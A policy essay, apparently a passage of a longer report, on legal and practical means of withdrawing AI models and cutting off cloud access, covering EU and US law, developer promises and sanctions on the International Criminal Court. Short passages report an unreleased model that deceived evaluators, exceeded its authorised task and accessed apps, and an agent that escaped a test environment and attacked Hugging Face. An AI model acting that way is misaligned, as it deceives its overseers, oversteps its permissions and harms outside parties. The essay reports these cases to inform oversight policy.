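The EU's "withdrawal" is therefore mostly a form of denial, while its "recall" is closer to withdrawing access. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do both by switching the model off. If customers hold the weights, the developer can stop new downloads, which would count as a withdrawal, but it would need the customers' help to carry out a recall. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, not what it achieves, so a developer that asked its customers to delete their copies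 might have carried out a recall in the legal sense even if half of them ignored the request.

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to act immediately if they have reason to think a system breaks the Act. They must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Article 83*, national authorities can also restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if its provider doesn't fix a paperwork problem, such as a missing declaration of conformity, in time.

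The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are already in force. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026, and can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

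It is less clear what recalling a model would involve. The Act's definitions cover AI systems. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act treats a model, essentially a set of weights, as one component of a system. The Commission would presumably apply the same definition to models by analogy. This would work for a model on its developer's servers, but if the weights have been published, the Commission could do little more than stop the developer from distributing more copies.

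In one area, EU law already sets different duties for developers depending on how much control they keep. The July amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the preamble, providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a website, could be expected to follow up reports of misuse. If someone gets around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, for example through "open-source releases".

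Requiring developers to do the impossible would make little sense. But if a developer owes less after release because it has given up control, it can avoid the duty by giving up control. The preamble partly prevents this by also requiring reasonable safeguards before release. Developers would still have an incentive to give up control unless those safeguards had to be stronger whenever later correction would be difficult.

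### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require developers to withdraw dangerous models or let the state order them to. Developers that break the commitments in their frameworks face financial penalties, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. A promise to take down a dangerous model could therefore become enforceable, but only if the developer included it in its framework.

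New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows much the same approach. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. Even the ban was mainly about denying access rather than withdrawing it.

California came closer to a withdrawal duty in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill's definition covered only copies that the developer controlled, so developers that published their weights would not have had to shut down copies controlled by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2026 he revived the "kill switch" idea in an order to state agencies, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

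The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, came out on November 18. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the state envisions several layers of intervention rather than one switch, and that developers would have to report most incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In the formula for the share of use denied, faster reporting would shorten the time before the state could act by up to 13 days.

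Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill in Congress in July 2026 that would create a similar federal power. It would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

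### Anthropic's draft bill

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic circulated its own draft among a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model's release or use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists what Commerce would have to show:

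- the risk is foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- it comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first suspension would last 45 days. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

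Critics objected mainly to the burden of proof. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thinks a court order would probably be harder to get than it is now.

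Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the proposal to the way courts already handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also promised to revise the draft to clarify that states keep a role in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because some mistakes with advanced AI could be permanent. He wants a formal process in which models are taken down first and the decision can then be challenged quickly in court.

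Mowshowitz seems right about models on a developer's servers, as long as the court hears the case quickly, because the developer can restore such a model within hours if the court finds the order unjustified. Anthropic has just been through the Fable 5 suspension and has good reason to fear abuse. Its draft might not have prevented that suspension, though, because Commerce used export controls, which Cimino said the draft would leave in place.

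The draft's requirement that a risk be imminent causes a different problem for published weights. No one can stop such a model after its release, when the harm may still be a year or two away. Commerce might therefore be unable to show an imminent risk until it is too late for a court order to work. For irreversible releases, a better test would be how likely the harm is over the whole time that people will be able to use the model.

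### What developers have promised

Some AI developers have explicitly promised in their safety frameworks to withdraw models. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "de-deploy" a model found to need stronger safeguards than it could provide, and to replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to cut off the accounts involved in a catastrophic event, and to shut a system down temporarily if leaving it on would materially increase the danger.

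Meta's framework of February 2025 emphasized decisions made before release. Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its main models, promised not to release any model it rated as high risk and to stop developing any it rated as critical. It could keep both promises without being able to withdraw weights it had already published.

When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged that it would be unable to revoke access or add safeguards afterwards. Before release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could do with it. The retrained model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability, and the company went ahead with the release. This test differed from the usual one because refusals and account bans, which count as safeguards for an API, offer little protection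 once someone can retrain the model.

Several developers have also made a broader promise under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signatories promise to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are unacceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

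Companies have thus adopted much of what O'Brien and colleagues proposed, at least for hosted models. They ban users, add classifiers and sometimes take whole models offline. But a company usually decides for itself when a risk is bad enough to act. O'Brien and colleagues listed harm to the company and coordination problems among the obstacles to acting. A company that takes down its best model loses income, and its customers may move to a competitor whose model is no safer.

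### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped for a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that these measured whether the model stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately.

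OpenAI denied access from the start rather than withdrawing it later, so it disrupted no customers and left no outsider with the model's answers or weights. It gave up expected sales, but it didn't have to find users, verify their nationality or persuade a cloud company to act.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A company under more commercial pressure could have seen the same evidence and released the model with a warning. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented that unless the company's own framework ruled it out.

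Withholding a model from the public leaves it running inside the company. In July 2026, an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent used a combination of OpenAI's models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released. Withholding that model did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI needed a way to detect and stop the model on its own machines. A legal duty that starts only when a developer releases a model would not cover this kind of accident.

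### How strict should checks before release be?

If nobody can withdraw a model after release, the case for strict checks beforehand is straightforward, because the developer can't cut off access when a fault appears. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can argue that some faults only appear in use, and that an early release to a small group may reveal them sooner than another six months of private tests. It can then argue for lighter checks before such a release, provided it can reliably shut off access.

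The earlier formula can show how much lighter. Let q be the chance that the checks miss a serious fault, and h the harm per day while people use the faulty model. As before, T is the intended period of use, d the time to detection and c the time to cut-off. If harm builds up at a steady rate, then

expected harm with an off-switch = q × h × (d + c)

expected harm without one = q × h × T

For published weights to be as safe as a hosted model, the chance of missing a fault must be T/(d + c) times smaller. Suppose people would use the model for three years (T) and the developer could find and stop a fault in the hosted version within 30 days (d + c). The factor is then 1,095/30, or about 36. If checks that miss 10% of serious faults are good enough for the hosted model, the checks on published weights should miss no more than about 0.3%.

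That standard would be very demanding, and perhaps impossible to meet for now, because nobody can measure a miss rate that small. It also depends on withdrawal working. If there is a 5% chance that someone steals the hosted model's weights at the start and uses them for the full three years, the average period of harmful use rises from 30 days to 83, and the factor falls from 36 to about 13. A developer that wants lighter checks because it can withdraw a model should therefore have to show that it can protect the weights. It should also have to practise the withdrawal, including with any cloud companies that sell the model.

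The larger weakness is the assumption that harm occurs at a steady rate. If someone can get instructions for a biological weapon on the first day, the factor is close to one, and a hosted model needs checks almost as strict as those for published weights. Lighter checks make more sense for harms that build up over time, such as fraud, or a coding fault that makes customers' software slightly less secure each day.

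Staged release can help even with sudden harms, but mostly by denying access in the first place. If a developer starts with 100 organisations that it has vetted, almost everyone who might misuse the model still lacks access when the first faults appear, so the developer can fix them before letting more people in. Staged release works badly when the developer releases the model's weights, because one of the 100 organisations could leak them, and the developer could then no longer control who else gets the model.

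There is also a case against making the checks on published weights 36 times stricter. Outside researchers can study and repair a model whose weights they have, and withholding a model prevents little harm if a similar one is already public. These are reasons to compare a new model with what people can already download, as OpenAI could do for gpt-oss. These reasons are weaker for a model well ahead of everything public. Developers of such a model should have to do almost all of their checking before release, and a promise to recall the weights afterwards should count for nothing.

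## What harm can cut-offs do, and what limits them?

The controls that let a provider cut off a dangerous user can also cut off a harmless one. The provider may make a mistake, an intruder may get hold of the controls, or a government may order a cut-off for political reasons. The damage often reaches people who never dealt with the provider, such as the customers of a business that has lost access.

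### Mistakes, intruders and insiders

Mistaken bans are probably the most common harm. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, which is roughly a minimum for its mistakes because most banned users never appealed. If mistakes were as common among all its bans as among those appealed, Anthropic would have wrongly closed 1.2 million accounts. That figure is probably much too high, since someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, but the true number could still be several times 42,000.

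A provider can also cut off a customer by accident. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google's staff had left a setting blank when they created the cloud, so the system gave it a fixed term and deleted it when the term ended. Members couldn't see their accounts online for about a week. UniSuper had kept backups with another provider, which helped it recover.

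Insiders can do similar damage on purpose. In September 2018, a former Cisco engineer who still had access to the company's AWS account deleted 456 virtual machines behind Webex Teams, a messaging and video service. More than 16,000 accounts went down for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. The engineer reached only Cisco's machines, but someone with the same access to a cloud provider's own control plane could shut down many customers' machines at once.

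### The International Criminal Court

The best-known political case involves the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The United States is not a member. In February 2025, the Trump administration put the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, under sanctions, which generally forbid Americans to provide services to the person named. By May, Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025). Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Africanews' *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunal's work* (2025)).

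Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout a process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both accounts could be true, because one employee can lose an email account while the rest of the organisation keeps its email. Microsoft wouldn't explain what it meant by "disconnection", according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Hugh Milward, a senior legal director at Microsoft, later told a committee of the UK Parliament that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's email. Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

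So it remains unclear who closed the account, but it may not matter much. If Microsoft told the court that it could no longer lawfully serve Khan, the court may have had little choice, even if one of its own administrators disconnected him. Khan lost his post in July 2026 after a separate disciplinary process over alleged misconduct, according to Just Security, but the United States continued to extend the sanctions, adding the court's president, Tomoko Akane, on August 18 (Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026)).

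On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the court itself. The same day, the Treasury issued several general licences, exemptions anyone can use without applying. According to Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, one licence lets companies maintain or wind down their dealings with the court until April 7, 2027. Another permits telecommunications, cloud services and support for business software. An American cloud company could therefore keep serving the court lawfully.

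These exemptions may not protect the court for long. In the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), the sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton points out that the United States can remove them at any time. He also expects companies to stop serving the court even where the law lets them continue, because for most of them the court isn't worth the risk. A court official said that more than 90% of its work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the beginning of 2025.

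Some suppliers and partners did leave. The Dutch company ProcoliX, which supplied cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court in September, before the United States had sanctioned the court itself (CNews, *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026)). A survey of 100 non-profit organisations found that at least 20 had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court over the sanctions (Comiteau, *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (2026)). A government can thus cause a company to cut off service without ordering it to, which makes the harm hard to limit by wording the order carefully.

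By late September, the court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German office suite, and paid staff months in advance in case the sanctions disrupted its payroll (Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026)). It had also decided to drop every system owned by a company under US jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). Sexton thinks a complete break is nearly impossible.

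ProcoliX's departure suggests that choosing a European supplier gives limited protection, because a European company may still need American banks and customers. The fact that OpenDesk is open source is more useful than its being European. If the company running it for the court withdrew, the court could keep its copy and look for someone else to run it.

### What Europe and the cloud companies have done

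At the end of April 2025, about two weeks before the news about Khan's email, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would resist orders to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. Microsoft also offered to write this promise into its contracts with European governments and to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep its services running.

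This promise probably would not have helped Khan. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court, so there was no suspension to resist. The promise seems best suited to an order against a whole country or institution, but sanctions often start with one person. According to a German magazine cited by Techzine, Microsoft's lawyers have since concluded that the company only provides a technical platform and that customers decide which employees may use it. Under that policy, Microsoft would no longer intervene in a case like Khan's. But the US Treasury might still consider Microsoft to be providing a service to a sanctioned person who uses its software every day.

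AWS opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. People in the EU run it, and it is meant to keep working even if it loses its connection to the rest of AWS. This should help against a technical failure or a remote shutdown from AWS's Seattle headquarters. It helps less against US sanctions, because the Treasury could penalise the cloud's American parent company.

The Dutch government is testing its own alternative to Microsoft's software and expects a first release at the end of 2027 (Haslam, 2026, *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft and toward alternative NixOS-based software*). The headline overstates the change, because the government still depends on Microsoft while the trial is under way. The planned release would come more than two and a half years after Khan's email trouble became public.

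The EU could also use its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions and exposes them to fines if they do. Sexton doubts that it would work, since most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system. A bank would readily pay the fine, but a small supplier with no American customers might be more willing to obey the statute, particularly if its government promised to cover its losses.

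### Do buyers avoid suppliers that can cut them off?

If buyers fear a cut-off, they may choose chips they own, local suppliers or models they can download. Each cut-off would then weaken the power to withdraw access, because fewer of the people a government might want to stop would be using services it could reach.

A rough way to see who would switch is to compare the expected loss with the price of safety. Let a be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L the loss it would cause, and E the extra yearly cost of a supply that nobody can withdraw. Switching pays if

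a × L > E

Suppose a company would lose €10 million in a cut-off and would pay €500,000 a year more to run everything on its own machines. It should switch if it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 5%. An ordinary German manufacturer would probably put the chance far lower. The ICC could hardly have put it that low, because its prosecutor was already under sanctions. Sanctions on one international court also raise the risk for others, and Sexton suggests that the International Court of Justice could be next.

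Surveys suggest many buyers are worried. In a 2025 Gartner survey of technology managers in Western Europe, 61% said geopolitics would make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. But they were stating an intention, and market data show much less movement. Synergy Research Group found that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, then stayed there through 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70%. These figures predate the main events of 2026, so they can't show how buyers reacted, but they do show how far local suppliers have to go to match the large American companies on price and features.

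Rental prices for accelerators rose steeply in the year to November 2026, so any fear of cut-offs hasn't left data centers short of customers. Even Chinese developers, who have more reason than most to expect a cut-off, signed long leases abroad. Those leases are weaker evidence than they seem, because export controls kept the developers from buying the same chips legally. The stockpiling of restricted chips in China also suggests that buyers there do worry about losing access.

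The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should be a good test of how much harm cutting off a model API does, but nobody seems to have published what it cost customers in total or how many changed suppliers afterwards. The cost was probably modest for most Fable 5 users, since Opus 4.8 was still available. A company like Notion, whose product also offered other models, only had to disable the suspended one. Security teams that had chosen Mythos 5 for its unusual abilities probably had more trouble finding a substitute.

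Many customers may respond by keeping a second supplier ready instead of leaving the first. This lowers L and is usually much cheaper than owning everything. It protects well against mistakes and outages, but it also helps a user who deserves to be cut off.

The argument that revocability undermines itself therefore seems right for users who have a specific reason to expect a cut-off, but weak so far for everyone else. This is still a serious problem for governments, because the users they most want to be able to cut off have such a reason. Political cut-offs make the problem worse by giving courts, charities and allied governments a reason to expect one too.

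### What safeguards cost in speed

Safeguards can reassure ordinary customers, but some give a guilty user more time. Under the earlier formula, each day between detection and cut-off reduces the share of intended use denied by 1/T, where T is the planned length of use in days. Giving 30 days' notice therefore reduces that share by 30 percentage points for a 100-day project and by about two for a planned 3.9-year chip rental.

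| Safeguard | Example | Delay before the cut-off | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | BIS must explain a licence denial within five days | None, if they come afterwards | May reveal how the provider detects misuse |
| Notice | 30 days to end dealings with newly sanctioned ICC officials | The whole notice period | The user can copy weights and data |
| Appeal | Google's promise to answer within two business days | None | An innocent user is offline meanwhile |
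| Court order first | Anthropic's draft bill | Days or weeks, depending on the court | Secret evidence may be hard to use |
| Graduated restriction | Microsoft disabling only some of an Israeli ministry's services | Little, if the provider can isolate the misuse | Some misuse may continue |
| Essential-service exception | Cloud services for the ICC | None for other uses; exempt uses continue | Users may disguise other work as exempt |
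| Time to retrieve data | AWS's 30 days after some terminations | None, if the machines stop first | The user keeps what it made |

Giving customers reasons and a chance to appeal need not delay a cut-off, because both can come afterwards. A provider that needs to hide its detection methods can still name the rule it thinks the customer broke. By contrast, when the government first demanded that Fable 5 be suspended, it reportedly gave Anthropic almost no details, so the company had little to answer or correct.

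Notice is the safeguard that carries the most risk when a user has something to steal, but it is often harmless in sanctions on individuals. *General License No. 12* (2026), from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gave people until September 17 to wind down transactions with those OFAC had sanctioned on August 18. Payments to a sanctioned person generally had to go into a blocked account, so the other parties could finish their business without giving the sanctioned people free use of the money. A cloud provider could similarly let a suspended customer's own clients retrieve their records while keeping the customer's accelerators off.

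Exceptions work best when they are narrow. OFAC's *General License No. 6* lets suppliers provide people under the ICC sanctions with medicine, medical devices and software updates for those devices, for personal use. Training a large model under that exception would be hard. An exemption for all of a hospital's computing would be much easier to abuse, because the hospital's rented accelerators can run any program.

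Court review after a cut-off doesn't delay the cut-off, but the person affected can wait a long time for a ruling. On July 9, 2025, the United States sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the occupied Palestinian territories, under the same order it used against the International Criminal Court. A judge ordered her removal from the sanctions list on May 13, 2026, 308 days later, though part of that time passed before anyone sued. An appeals court put the ruling on hold nine days after it was issued, and by May 28 the government had reportedly listed her again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*. Proposals to take a model down first and argue in court later therefore need a deadline for the court, or a rule that the suspension ends automatically if the government misses a deadline.

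How sure should a provider be before it cuts someone off while it investigates? Let p be the chance that the suspicion is correct, H the daily harm if a guilty user continues, and L now the daily harm of stopping an innocent one. Stopping first does less expected harm if

p > L/(L + H)

Suppose misuse of a hospital's cloud account would do $10,000 of harm a day, and shutting the account would do $90,000 of harm a day if the hospital were innocent. The provider should be at least 90% sure of misuse before it shuts the account. The length of the investigation doesn't affect this threshold if it is the same whether or not the provider shuts the account. If the provider could stop only the suspicious machines, so that an innocent hospital would lose $10,000 a day, 50% would be enough. Graduated restrictions can therefore let a provider act sooner, because it needs less evidence. But the provider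 has to know which machines are suspicious, and one that has leased out a whole cluster often doesn't.
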